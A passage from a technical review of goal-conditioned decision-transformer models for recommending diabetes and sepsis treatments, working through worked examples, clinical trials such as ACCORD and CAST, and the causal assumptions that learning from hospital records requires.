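With four visits, a goal that 30% of patients reach, and a 10% chance at each visit that a patient responds unusually, the formula allows a shortfall of up to 8.5. The return can't exceed 4, so this limit guarantees nothing. If the chance of an unusual response were 1%, the limit would be 0.85, which would be informative, but few treatments are that predictable. *ClinSDT* also breaks the third assumption by keeping its target fixed.

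Choosing a better goal can't always solve the problem. In one example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, the only possible results are success and failure, and the better action is the rarer one. Suppose doctors give 10% of patients a treatment that works 90% of the time, and give the rest one that works 10% of the time. Each treatment accounts for half of the successes, so a model asked for success recommends each half the time. Following the model would raise the success rate from 18% to 50%, but always giving the better treatment would raise it to 90%.

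Luck also affects the diabetes model in another way, because Lee and colleagues set its goal to the lowest HbA1c reading still to come. Suppose two drugs work equally well and doctors prescribe them equally often. On either drug, each later reading has a 20% chance of falling below 6.8%, independently of the others. Doctors then test patients on the first drug twice and patients on the second six times. The chance of at least one reading below 6.8% is 36% on the first drug and 74% on the second. Given a goal below 6.8%, an exact model would recommend the second drug 67% of the time, only because of the extra tests.

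Asking for a low HbA1c also favours a drug that makes HbA1c more erratic. Suppose readings average 7.2% on both drugs and follow a bell-shaped distribution, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points on one and 0.6 on the other. The chance of a reading below 6.6% is about 0.1% on the steady drug and 16% on the erratic one, so nearly every patient with such a low goal would have taken the erratic drug. Lee and colleagues tested changes to the network's design but not to the goal, so their results don't show how much these effects influence the real model. Labelling each prescription with the average of several later readings would reduce both effects.

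### Why exact conditioning can't lower the success rate

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the best defence of the method. He proves that when records end in either success or failure, a policy that exactly matches the treatments given in the successful ones succeeds at least as often as the policy that produced the records.

For a single decision, let q be a treatment's success rate. The original policy's success rate is the average of q, weighted by how often doctors used each treatment. The conditioned policy multiplies each of those weights by q and rescales them to sum to one, so its success rate is the average of q² divided by the average of q. The average of the squares is never less than the square of the average, so the new rate is at least as high as the old one. The argument extends to a series of visits because, if changing one decision this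 way does no harm in any state, changing every decision this way does no harm either.

Russo also shows exactly how much a single decision improves. He defines the *action-influence* of a state as

(standard deviation of q / average of q)²

where both are taken over the treatments as doctors chose them. It is zero if doctors always chose the same treatment or if every treatment worked equally well. He proves that it equals two other quantities. One is the relative gain in the success rate from changing that decision. The other is a measure of how far the new policy moved from the old one, known as the chi-squared divergence, which adds up (new probability − old probability)² / old probability over the treatments.

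In Example 1, q is 0.6 for one drug and 0.4 for the other, so the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. The action-influence is (0.1/0.5)², or 0.04. The success rate rose from 50% to 52%, a relative gain of 0.02/0.50, which is also 0.04. The divergence is (0.6 − 0.5)²/0.5 + (0.4 − 0.5)²/0.5, also 0.04. Over several visits, the total relative gain is at least as large as the action-influence of the first state.

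The identity means that an exactly conditioned policy fails by staying close to what doctors already do. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is only 1% of the improvement possible from always choosing the better option. This is a relatively safe way to fail in medicine, but patients gain almost nothing.

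It also suggests an easy check. Before treating anyone, a hospital can compare the conditioned model with a behaviour-cloning model, using only the recorded states of successful patients. If the two nearly agree, conditioning on the goal has added little. If they differ a lot, the result is harder to interpret, because the divergence equals the gain only for an exact policy, and a poorly trained network can also differ from doctors through error. Russo leaves open how well the check works in practice.

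This result is compatible with the gambling example. In the training data, one of the three actions always paid 1 and another paid 1 half the time, so half of the records had a return of exactly 1. The conditioned policy raises that share to 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or 83%. It achieves the requested return much more often, but its average return is still poor because aiming for a return of exactly 1 is different from aiming for a high average.

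### What the guarantee assumes

Russo's proof requires the success event to match the true aim. He simulates what happens when it doesn't, using 100 options. One reliably returns about 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. Defining success as a return above a moderately high threshold worked better than using the return itself, because the reliable option stood out more clearly. With a very high threshold, the successes came mostly from options with erratic returns, and average performance fell below that of the original policy. A goal that omits a drug's harms can go wrong in the same way.

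Russo describes a way to label outcomes on a scale that preserves the guarantee. The designer rescales each outcome to between 0 and 1 and uses it as the probability of marking the record a success. A result of 0.8 then counts as a success 80% of the time, and the success rate equals the average rescaled outcome. The diabetes model and *ClinSDT* condition on particular numbers instead, so the guarantee doesn't cover their patients' average HbA1c or SAPS-II score.

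The proof also requires the state to contain everything relevant. If doctors gave a drug mainly to less severely ill patients and the record doesn't show severity, the q in the formula isn't the drug's own success rate. Russo adds that when the records come from several policies, the state may have to include the full history. Hospital records come from many doctors with different habits, and a patient's earlier prescriptions help reveal those habits. The diabetes model loses some of this information each time it shortens a record.

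Even when the guarantee holds, it compares the model with the average of all the doctors. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) points out that this can be a low standard if the people in the records were pursuing different aims. The paper divides the method into two steps. The first pools everyone's actions, whatever their aim, which can make performance worse. The second reweights the pool by success, which improves it. In the paper's worked example, the net result is about 13% worse than the original policies.

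The same thing can happen with the drugs in Example 1. Suppose half the doctors were aiming for the stated goal and gave drug A to 90% of their patients. The other half had a different priority, such as avoiding low blood sugar, and gave drug A to 10%. Each drug still went to half the patients, so the model again achieves 52%. This is better than the 50% rate across all the doctors, but worse than the 58% achieved by those who shared the clinician's goal. Records are likely to mix goals in this way because diabetes targets differ between patients.

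Finally, the proof applies to the exact policy, which a real network only approximates. The network in Example 1 has to learn a 60/40 split from the successful patients. Its average loss is 0.673 if it learns the split perfectly and 0.693 if it learns nothing from the goal and stays at 50/50. The two-point gain in success depends on this 0.02 difference in loss, which noise in a small dataset could easily hide.

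### Drawing a treatment or taking the top choice

The guarantee also requires drawing treatments at random from the learned probabilities. If the model gives drug A 60% and drug B 40%, then 60% of similar patients must receive A and 40% must receive B. A clinical system would more naturally always recommend the treatment with the highest probability. In Example 1, always choosing A achieves the best possible rate of 60%, but always recommending the most probable treatment can also make matters worse.

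**Example 2.** Doctors give drug A to 60% of patients, and it succeeds 50% of the time. They give drug B to the other 40%, and it succeeds 70% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 70%, or 58%. Conditioned on success, the model gives A a probability of 0.30/0.58, or 51.7%, and B a probability of 0.28/0.58, or 48.3%.

| How patients are treated | Patients given drug A | Success rate |
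|---|---|---|
| By the doctors | 60% | 58% |
| By drawing from the model's probabilities | 51.7% | 59.7% |
| By always taking the model's top choice | 100% | 50% |
| By always giving the better drug | 0% | 70% |

Sampling treatments from the model's probabilities raises the success rate slightly, as Russo's theorem guarantees. Always choosing the most probable treatment lowers it by eight points, because every patient then receives the worse drug. The model correctly learned that drug B is more common among successes than among patients overall, but the difference was too small to outweigh the doctors' preference for A.

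The top choice is the treatment with the highest product of popularity and success rate. With two drugs, the more popular one is the top choice whenever the ratio of their popularity is larger than the ratio of their success rates. Here doctors gave A 1.5 times as often as B, while B succeeded 1.4 times as often as A, so the top choice is A. A behaviour-cloning model would also choose A, so the goal did not change the recommendation.

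Both the diabetes model and *ClinSDT* select the treatment they score highest. *ClinSDT* does this at every step of its tests, choosing from 25 dose pairs. When a clinician enters a range of HbA1c goals, the diabetes model selects the treatment with the highest probability at any goal in the range. This adds another bias towards common practice, because the highest probability may come from the goal at which doctors' prescriptions were most uniform, whether or not those drugs worked best.

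Russo's theorem wouldn't cover *ClinSDT*'s finished policy even if the system drew doses at random from its probabilities. The second training stage adjusts the network's raw scores towards 1 for the selected dose pair and 0 for the other 24. If training achieved this exactly, the usual conversion from scores to probabilities would give the selected pair only about 10% and each of the others almost 4%. The theorem doesn't apply because these probabilities no longer reflect how often doctors gave a dose before a good result.

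Drawing treatments at random would also be hard to defend in clinical practice, because two identical patients could receive different advice, and a doctor who asked twice about the same patient could get different answers. In Example 2, half the patients would still receive the drug with the lower success rate.

Another solution is to divide the model's probability for each treatment by the probability from a behaviour-cloning model trained on the same records. By the formula, this cancels the doctors' preference and leaves each treatment's success rate relative to the average. In Example 2 the ratio is 0.86 for drug A and 1.21 for drug B, so the system would recommend B. For rarely used treatments, however, both probabilities are small, and a slight error in either can produce a large ratio. Value-based methods have much the same problem with rare treatments.

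### Conditioning on expected outcomes

Paster and colleagues propose a way to keep the goal prompt but remove the luck from it. Their method, ESPER, labels each history with the average result of similar behaviour instead of the result that happened to follow. It has three phases:

1. A network sorts the histories into groups. Its training encourages groups that help to predict which actions someone took, and penalises groups that help a second network to predict what happened next. Histories should therefore end up together because of how people acted, regardless of how lucky they were.
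2. Another network estimates the average return of each group.
3. A decision transformer trains in the usual way, with these averages in place of the actual returns.

In the gambling example, everyone who took the same action should fall into the same group. Winning and losing gambles then both get the label −2.5, and only the safe action gets the label 1. In Example 2, the method would ideally label patients on drug A with 50% and those on drug B with 70%. A request for 70% would then produce drug B every time, whether the system draws at random or takes the top choice.

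Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on the gambling example and two games involving chance. One was Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes fails to block the rightmost column. The other was a shortened version of 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. The table gives each method's best average return, out of a maximum of 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
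|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about Connect Four, as its text says return conditioning achieved no more than 0.2. The results for 2048 are clearer. Training on all five million recorded steps instead of 5% of them didn't improve the return-conditioned model, while ESPER came closer to the requested returns. That would make it easier to choose a target for a patient.

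None of the papers on the clinical models described earlier reports using ESPER, and applying it to patients would be difficult. It needs a network that predicts the next state reasonably well, which is much harder for a patient with sepsis than for a board game. Its training is sensitive to settings, and different runs can produce different groups. Paster and colleagues corrected an early version of their theory after other researchers found a counterexample. The guarantee now requires a policy that uses the full history, although simpler versions worked well in their tests. ESPER removes luck that arises after treatment, but it doesn't separate the effect of treatment from differences in how healthy the patients were to begin with.

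*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) presents another method that separates what the decision-maker controls from what is left to chance. Its policies provably achieve the outcomes they are conditioned on, and the method outperformed ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments. The paper acknowledges that the method still falls short at combining parts of different histories.

### Combining good parts of different histories

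Removing luck doesn't help if no recorded patient followed the best course of treatment from start to finish. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example of this, which can be restated in terms of two clinics. At the first clinic, patients start on drug A or drug B. Drug A produces a partial response, but the doctors never follow it with a second drug, so none of their patients reach the goal. The second clinic treats patients who achieved the same partial response in another way. Its doctors always add the second drug, and all of these patients reach the goal.

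The best plan for a new patient at the first clinic is drug A followed by the second drug. A value-based method can find this plan by learning the value of a partial response from the second clinic's data, then using that value to evaluate drug A. A goal-conditioned model has no example of a patient who started at the first clinic and was treated successfully. P(g | s) is therefore zero and the formula for the first prescription is undefined, so the network's recommendation is an extrapolation.

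Access to the whole history can make this worse. Once a patient at the first clinic has a partial response, a model that uses only the current state could learn from the second clinic and recommend the second drug. But every patient with the same full history went without that drug, so a model that uses the history has no matching example to learn from. This conflicts with Russo's point that the state may need the full history. The history helps to distinguish patients who only appear similar, but it can also separate patients whose records would have been useful for treating each other. The diabetes model discards earlier visits, which may make some combinations easier.

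Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a point had to move around a wall to reach a target. Some recorded paths led from the start to a middle region, and others from there to the target. A small network that used only the current position did almost as well as value-based methods, while the Decision Transformer failed completely. When the researchers added misleading paths that also began at the start, the small network failed too. It had succeeded earlier by following the most common first move, which happened to be the right one.

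Even if some patients did follow the best course, there may be very few of them. Suppose a goal requires the right choice at five visits in a row, and doctors make that choice 30% of the time at each. Only 0.24% of patients would receive the whole sequence, or about 12 in a dataset the size of the Korean one. A value-based method needs only separate examples of each good choice, which are common. The second training stage of *ClinSDT* doesn't solve this problem, because it judges each dose only by the next score and so would rule out one that makes that score slightly worse but improves later ones.

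Conditioning does better when most of the recorded decisions are already good. On a simulated task with only 25 human demonstrations, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that return-conditioned methods worked well while a simple value-based method was unstable. With 5,000 demonstrations from an expert policy, the value-based methods caught up. Medical records resemble the smaller dataset in that trained people made the decisions. But in the simulated task the same action always had the same effect, whereas patients can respond differently to the same treatment.

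## What if the goal is wrong, incomplete or out of reach?

A model could always choose the drug most likely to bring a patient's HbA1c below 7.0% and still harm patients. A low HbA1c might not make them healthier, the drug that lowers it most might have dangerous side effects, or a particular patient might have almost no chance of reaching that target. These are problems with the goal, so making the model more accurate wouldn't remove them.

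### When reaching a target does harm

HbA1c and SAPS-II are *surrogate outcomes*, measurements that researchers use in place of what matters to patients, such as survival. They are convenient because they change within hours or months, while deaths and complications can take years. Observational studies link higher HbA1c to worse outcomes, but they can't show whether patients benefit when drugs lower it. In these studies, each extra percentage point was associated with an 18% higher risk of heart attacks and similar events and a 12% to 14% higher risk of death.

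The ACCORD trial tested this in 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and a high risk of heart disease. Researchers randomly assigned half the patients to an HbA1c target below 6.0% and the other half to a target of 7.0% to 7.9% (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008, *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes*). After a year, median HbA1c was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. Over an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients died in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group, or about one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment 17 months early, but deaths in that group were still higher at five years, at 7.6% against 6.4%, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

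Nobody has fully explained the extra deaths. Patients in the intensive group took more drugs, gained more weight and needed medical help for low blood sugar about three times as often. A later review, *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*, reports that low blood sugar was the suspected cause, but the trial offers little support for this. According to *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*, the investigators found no explanation when they looked at severe low blood sugar, weight change and individual drugs, and they classified only one death in each group as probably related to low blood sugar.

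The harm also didn't appear in every trial of strict control. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with ADVANCE, a trial of 11,140 patients whose intensive group also reached a median HbA1c of 6.4%. Deaths in that group were 7% lower than in the comparison group, a difference that could have been due to chance. A treatment that raises the death rate and one that doesn't can therefore lead to the same HbA1c, and a model that conditions only on HbA1c can't distinguish between them.

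Blood sugar targets in intensive care are a similar cautionary example. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) reports the NICE-SUGAR trial, which enrolled 6,104 adults at 42 hospitals. Doctors used insulin to aim for a blood glucose of 81 to 108 mg/dL in one group and 180 mg/dL or less in the other. Within 90 days, 829 patients (27.5%) had died in the first group and 751 (24.9%) in the second, or about one extra death for every 38 patients given the tighter target. Severe low blood sugar occurred in 6.8% of the first group and 0.5% of the second.

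The third trial, CAST, is the closest parallel to goal conditioning, because every patient in the comparison had already reached the goal. The patients had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra heartbeats, which are a risk factor for sudden death. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors tried drugs on 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. The researchers then randomly assigned those 1,727 to an active drug or a placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) gives the final results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on either drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. If the goal had been "no extra heartbeats", hindsight labelling would have marked the first-phase prescriptions that suppressed the beats as successes.

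### What a model would learn from ACCORD

The ACCORD figures make it possible to estimate how much the choice of goal matters. Suppose a model trained on the trial's records had to choose between the intensive and standard strategies, which doctors used about equally often. At one year, at least half of the intensive group had an HbA1c of 6.4% or lower. At most a quarter of the standard group were below 7.0%, so no more than a quarter can have been at 6.4% or lower. By the formula in the previous section, a model given the goal "6.4% or lower" would assign the intensive strategy a probability of at least

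50 / (50 + 25) = 67%

Given survival as the goal, the same model would use the survival rates of 95% for the intensive strategy and 96% for the standard one, and assign the standard strategy a probability of 96 / (95 + 96), or 50.3%. The model would therefore favour the safer strategy only slightly when given the goal that matters, although it clearly favours the strategy with more deaths when given the surrogate. If clinicians had prescribed the intensive strategy even slightly more often, the model could favour it under the survival goal too.

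Hindsight labelling could also hide the harm. In a later analysis of the ACCORD deaths, the intensive strategy appeared riskier than the standard one only among patients whose average HbA1c stayed above 7%. Those patients' prescriptions would receive high HbA1c labels, so the examples for a low goal would come mainly from patients who had responded well. The model would learn little about patients for whom the same aggressive treatment failed.

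The "normal" prompt that Lee and colleagues tested sets an HbA1c goal of 4.0% to 5.6%. That whole range is below ACCORD's intensive target, which most of the intensive group missed even though they saw their doctors at least every two months. The comparison isn't exact, because the diabetes model's goal applies to the lowest later reading, while the ACCORD doctors were trying to keep HbA1c low throughout. Still, the "normal" range describes people without diabetes, so it is a poor default goal for treating people who have it.

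The American Diabetes Association is more cautious. According to Knowt's *ADA 2025 Standards*, a set of study notes on its guidance, the usual HbA1c goal of below 7% applies to many adults without severe or frequent low blood sugar, and a lower goal is allowed if it is safe and acceptable to the patient. A doctor following this advice might enter 6.5% for one patient and 8.0% for a frail older one, but would rarely have reason to enter 5.0%.

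### Harms missing from the goal

Even when a lower HbA1c would help a patient, it matters how the patient gets there.

**Example 3.** Doctors give drugs A and B equally often to similar patients. Drug A gets 30% of the patients who take it to the target but causes severe low blood sugar in 20%. Drug B gets 25% to the target and causes severe low blood sugar in 1%. When the goal is to reach the target, the model assigns drug A a probability of 30 / (30 + 25), or about 55%, and drug B about 45%.

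For every 100 patients, drug A gets five more to the target than drug B but causes severe low blood sugar in 19 more. Suppose reaching the target adds 1 point and a severe episode subtracts w points. Drug A then scores an average of 0.30 − 0.20w and drug B scores 0.25 − 0.01w, so B is better whenever w is greater than 0.05/0.19, or about 0.26. The model's recommendation of A makes sense only if a severe episode matters at most about a quarter as much as reaching the target. Because such an episode can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness, few patients would give it so little weight.

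One solution is to define success as reaching the target without a severe episode. The effect depends on which patients have the episodes:

| What the model conditions on | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the target | 55% | 45% |
| Reaching it without a severe episode, if episodes are equally common whether or not patients reach it | 49% | 51% |
| Reaching it without a severe episode, if only patients who reach it have episodes | 29% | 71% |

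The preference for drug B in the second row is surprisingly weak because this definition of success treats a severe episode as no worse than missing the target, and most patients miss the target on either drug. The rescaling method that Russo describes can give severe episodes more weight. For example, a designer might score reaching the target without an episode as 1, missing it without an episode as 0.6, and any severe episode as 0. Under the second row's assumption, drug A then averages 0.58 and drug B 0.69, and the model assigns B 55%. But someone has to choose the 0.6, and different patients would choose different numbers.

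### Prompts that name what to avoid

A fixed score has the same drawback as a fixed reward: a clinician can't change it for one patient. *Prompting Decision Transformers for Zero-Shot Reach-Avoid Policies* describes an alternative, the Reach-Avoid Decision Transformer (RADT), in which the user specifies a goal and any number of regions to avoid. Each region is a box with a lower and an upper limit for every measurement in the state. To avoid low blood sugar, for example, a doctor might define a box that covers glucose below 54 mg/dL and any value of the other measurements.

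Training extends hindsight labelling from goals to harms. For each history, the procedure places boxes at random and sets a marker in the prompt to 1 if the history never entered one, and to 0 if it did. Suppose a patient's glucose readings were 140, 95, 50 and 110. With a box covering values below 54, the marker is 0 because of the reading of 50. With a box covering values above 200, it is 1. The procedure then copies each history and draws new boxes for the copy until the marker takes the opposite value. Since the treatments in both versions are identical, the network can learn that the marker refers to the boxes and not to some other feature of the history. When the trained network is used, the marker is always set to 1, the value for histories that stayed out of the boxes.

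None of the tests involved patients. In one, a simulated robot arm had to reach a point without passing through a box. RADT trained on boxes up to 0.16 units wide, and at that width the arm spent about 5% of its steps inside the box. With boxes 0.24 units wide, it spent 41% of its steps inside, although it reached its goal every time. A competing method that needed retraining for each new width did slightly worse, at 46%. In a simulated maze, RADT also handled up to seven regions to avoid after training on three, but it spent more of its time inside them as their number grew.

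The third test is the closest to medicine. It used a simplified model of how 15 genes switch on and off as a mouse heart develops. In this model, the same action can have different results. The researchers ran RADT without any region to avoid, found the intermediate state it passed through most often, and named that state in the prompt as the one to avoid. From one starting point, RADT found a longer route that avoided the state. From another, it passed through the state less often. From a third, it still passed through the state every time, apparently because no other route existed, but left it sooner.

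These results are encouraging, but RADT learned from random actions, which is easier than learning from clinical records because no treatment has an advantage from past popularity. In the second row of the table above, drug B is the top choice by 51% to 49% because doctors used both drugs equally. If they had given drug A to 51% of patients, A would be the top choice again, even with a prompt to avoid severe low blood sugar.

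Clinic records also miss many of the harms that a doctor would want to name. If a patient's blood sugar falls at three in the morning, it will usually have recovered by the next appointment, so the glucose readings in the diabetes dataset wouldn't show the fall. Continuous glucose monitors, which take readings day and night, would provide better data. As Knowt summarises them, the Association's goals for people who use these monitors already combine a target with limits on harm. The goals are for patients to spend more than 70% of the time in the target range, less than 4% below 70 mg/dL and less than 1% below 54 mg/dL.

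### Targets the records rarely contain

A goal can be medically sensible but unrealistic for a particular patient. A goal-conditioned model's output doesn't show this, because its treatment probabilities always add up to 100%. In Example 1, the two drugs succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, and the model gave them probabilities of 60% and 40%. For a much sicker patient, the success rates might be 0.6% and 0.4%, but the model would still give 60% and 40%. The doctor needs to know the patient's overall chance of reaching the goal, P(g | s), but the formula divides by it, which removes it from the output.

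If a goal is outside the training data, the formula gives no guidance and the result depends on the network. Experiments with games and simulated robots have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that in one Atari game, a decision transformer could beat the best score in its training data when asked for a higher one. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports that performance could fall sharply when the requested return was higher than any in the data, depending on the quality of the data and the design of the network. The paper's proposed method gives good histories more weight and trains the network to stay close to recorded actions when the target is unusually high. This should make extreme requests less dangerous, but it doesn't make the goal more achievable.

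The diabetes model is poorly suited to rare goals because its codes for neighbouring goals start out unrelated. If no training sequence has the goal 4.2%, the code for 4.2% keeps roughly the random values it started with. If only two or three sequences have that goal, the network may memorise their prescriptions and recommend them with high confidence. The "normal" prompt increases this risk because an overconfident prediction for a single goal in the range can decide the recommendation. Lee and colleagues don't report how many training examples each goal in that range had.

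A goal may also fail to affect a model's recommendations as intended when the model has too few examples to learn from. Rahman and colleagues found some simulated patients for whom the short-term organ-score targets made no visible difference or led to worse treatment. Among the sickest patients, a version of their model without these targets did slightly better. They suspect that the data were too sparse. The sickest patients are also the ones whose doctors would most want to set a specific target. A doctor who lowered the target and received the same recommendation might take this as confirmation of the dose, even though the model had not used the new target.

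A user can also ask for a worse result. Lee and colleagues tested a prompt for an HbA1c higher than the patient later reached, with an upper limit just below 18%, and the model recommended drugs that a second model predicted would raise HbA1c slightly. A higher goal is sometimes appropriate, because a frail older patient may need less treatment and a looser target. But the records may not show how to reach such a goal safely. A prescription is labelled 8.5% when that was the patient's lowest later reading, often because treatment fell short and only sometimes because a doctor had deliberately relaxed it. Patients whose diabetes is hard to control often take insulin, so a request for 8.5% could lead the model to recommend insulin, one of the drugs most likely to cause low blood sugar. A goal of 15% has no medical use, and the system should reject it before the model produces an answer.

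### Checking whether a goal is realistic

The missing probability can come from a separate model that predicts the range of results for patients in the same state under usual care. If the records contain 400 similar patients and six of them got below 5.7%, the estimated chance is 1.5%. The system could show this figure beside its recommendation and withhold the recommendation when the figure is too low. It should also show how many similar patients it found. If none of 100 patients reached a goal, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or 26% if none of ten did.

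The same predictions could help to choose a target. The system might offer the doctor a range, from the typical result for similar patients to the result the best tenth achieved, instead of accepting any number. Some of the best tenth will just have been lucky, so the ambitious end of the range needs caution.

Another check, which needs no second model, is to run the same patient through the system with nearby goals and compare the recommendations. If changing the goal from 6.5% to 6.4% produces a completely different set of drugs, and the two sets weren't nearly tied, the network probably hasn't learned enough about one of the goals. If the recommendation stays the same from 6.0% to 9.0%, the goal doesn't affect the choice of drugs, and a clinician should know this before reading the recommendation as a way to reach the target. Neither result would show that the drugs are wrong for the patient.

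Predictions from past records depend on how patients were treated. If doctors rarely offered an effective combination of treatments, few patients will have reached a demanding goal, even if more could have. A low predicted chance is therefore a reason for a doctor to look more closely, not proof that the goal is impossible. A goal that patients are likely to reach may still be a bad one. In CAST, doctors suppressed extra heartbeats in three-quarters of their patients, but the drugs they used increased deaths.

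### Who should set the goal

Developers make part of this decision when they choose what the goal measures, before any clinician uses the system. Clinicians need to know what that definition includes and omits.

Letting clinicians choose the target is only a partial safeguard. Finfer and colleagues note that many professional organisations recommended tight glucose control in intensive care when they reported their trial. An expert panel choosing prompts then could easily have chosen the range that turned out to increase deaths. The Association's 2026 hospital guidance, as summarised by NEJM Clinician, instead advises starting or increasing treatment when glucose reaches 180 mg/dL at least twice in 24 hours. A hospital should base the permitted range of goals on randomised trials where they exist, and revise it when new trials change the evidence. Dose limits are a separate safeguard.

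Within that range, the choice depends partly on the patient. Intensive treatment in ACCORD meant more appointments, more than twice as many changes to drugs or doses each year, and an average weight gain of 3.5 kg over three years, compared with 0.4 kg under standard treatment. A bus driver who could lose control during an episode of low blood sugar may prefer a higher HbA1c. Someone who has watched a parent go blind from diabetes may accept more risk to keep it low. If two such patients have identical records, the model will give them the same advice unless the prompt reflects the difference.

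A single HbA1c number can express only part of such a preference. In Example 3, both patients might want the same HbA1c but disagree about how much risk of a severe episode is worth taking to reach it. They would learn more from the outcome rates, 30% and 20% for drug A against 25% and 1% for drug B, than from the model's 55% and 45%. A system that showed these rates would let each patient weigh them, but it would have to predict the benefits and harms of every treatment separately. In intensive care, many patients are too ill to take part in the decision, so doctors would have to discuss the patient's priorities with relatives, and they could hardly repeat that discussion for every four-hour target.

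## What must be true of the records for the learning to be sound?

The records must meet several conditions for the treatments that preceded a good result to be a guide to what would cause it. Nobody can check the most important condition from the records alone.

### Comparing treatments at one visit

Statisticians state these conditions in terms of potential outcomes. The potential outcome Y^a is the result a patient would have on treatment a, whether or not the patient received it. For the woman with diabetes, the record contains her potential outcome on metformin plus empagliflozin but not her outcome on metformin alone. *Information Borrowing from Partially Compatible Trajectories for Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) lists the standard assumptions in this notation.

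*Consistency* means that the recorded result is the potential outcome for the recorded treatment:

if A = a, then Y = Y^a

*As Good as it Gets* (2026) points out that this requires well-defined treatments, so that all versions under one label are equivalent. The diabetes model ignores doses, so "the result on insulin" has no single meaning. The label can also be wrong because, as Zhao notes, a recorded action may be an order that nobody carried out. A related assumption is that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's result. This would fail if one patient got the last free ventilator and another had to go without.

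The next condition is that doctors had no unrecorded reason for their choice that also affects the outcome. If H_t is everything in the record up to and including the state at visit t, the condition is

Y^a ⊥ A_t | H_t

where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "among patients with the same". Among patients with identical records, those who received a drug must have had the same prospects as those who didn't. Doctors may still differ in their habits, as long as those habits have nothing to do with how the patient would fare. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) gives four names for this assumption: sequential randomization, sequential ignorability, conditional exchangeability and no unmeasured confounders.

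The last condition is support, which means that patients with history H_t have some chance of receiving each treatment being compared: P(A_t = a | H_t) > 0.

If all of these conditions hold, then

P(Y^a = g | H_t) = P(g | H_t, A_t = a)

The left side is the success rate if every such patient received treatment a. The right side is the success rate among those who did receive it, which goal conditioning uses. With several visits, the conditions must hold at each one. The success rate of today's drug also assumes that doctors continue their usual care afterwards.

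Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) write in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that researchers often leave unstated the assumption that no unrecorded factor influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and that records of this kind almost always violate it. Clinicians respond to how a patient looks and what the patient tells them, and little of this is recorded as data. Emergency patients may have no earlier record at the hospital. Undiagnosed heart failure, for example, can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and the first antibiotics, and also makes the illness harder to treat.

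No statistical test can show that a dataset contains every such reason, so Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, advise researchers to ask clinicians what is missing. Published justifications can be much weaker. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (2025) defends the assumption that nothing is missing from its intensive-care data on the grounds that it used the preprocessing from the AI Clinician study, but preprocessing can't recover facts that doctors never wrote down.

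### Following treatment over time

A sequence model also needs a state that retains whatever matters in the patient's history, and small choices about how to summarise a patient can change most of the advice. Gottesman and colleagues sorted sepsis patients' current measurements into 100 groups, used the group as the state, and learned a dosing policy. They then repeated the sorting from four other random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, although the patients and the algorithm were the same. A transformer that uses the full history loses less information, but it can't use what was never recorded. Zhao warns that assuming the state is sufficient doesn't prove there is no confounding.

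Treatments outside the model's choices must either have no effect on the result or continue as they did in the records. If doctors who raise the vasopressor dose early also tend to start antibiotics early, a sepsis model that can't choose antibiotics will attribute the benefit of both to the vasopressor. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar problem when they let a system choose only when to put patients on a breathing tube. It recommended this noticeably more often than clinicians did, because it could identify patients who needed more care but could recommend no other treatment. The overuse disappeared when they added fluids and vasopressors to its choices.

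Time steps must be short enough to keep causes and effects in order. Suppose a patient's blood pressure falls at 8:30, the doctor starts a vasopressor at 9:00, and the pressure is normal by 10:00. A four-hour summary from 8:00 to noon shows a fairly normal average pressure and a vasopressor dose. If a model takes both the state and the action from this window, the drug appears to go to a patient who didn't need it, and the state already includes the drug's benefit.

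Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, avoided this by pairing each state with the treatment in the following window. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same group of patients. Ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies they list used only four-hour steps, which the AI Clinician made popular. In one of their two training setups, the policies with one- and two-hour steps had the best and most stable estimated results, but the pattern differed in the other. These estimates came from old records, so they show that the choice of step matters but not which one is best for patients.

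Finally, clinical practice must be stable enough for old decisions to be relevant to new ones. The diabetes model's input has no dates, so a prescription from 2015 and one from 2021 count equally, even if a new drug or guideline changed what doctors did in between. Testing on a random sample of the same records won't reveal the problem, because the training and test data cover the same years. Zhao recommends testing on later patients and at other hospitals instead.

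### When the record doesn't show severity

**Example 4.** Half of the patients with an illness are severely ill. Their doctors can tell which half, but the record doesn't show it. Doctors give the low dose of a drug to 80% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, and the high dose to the rest. For 1,000 patients, the successes are:

| | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
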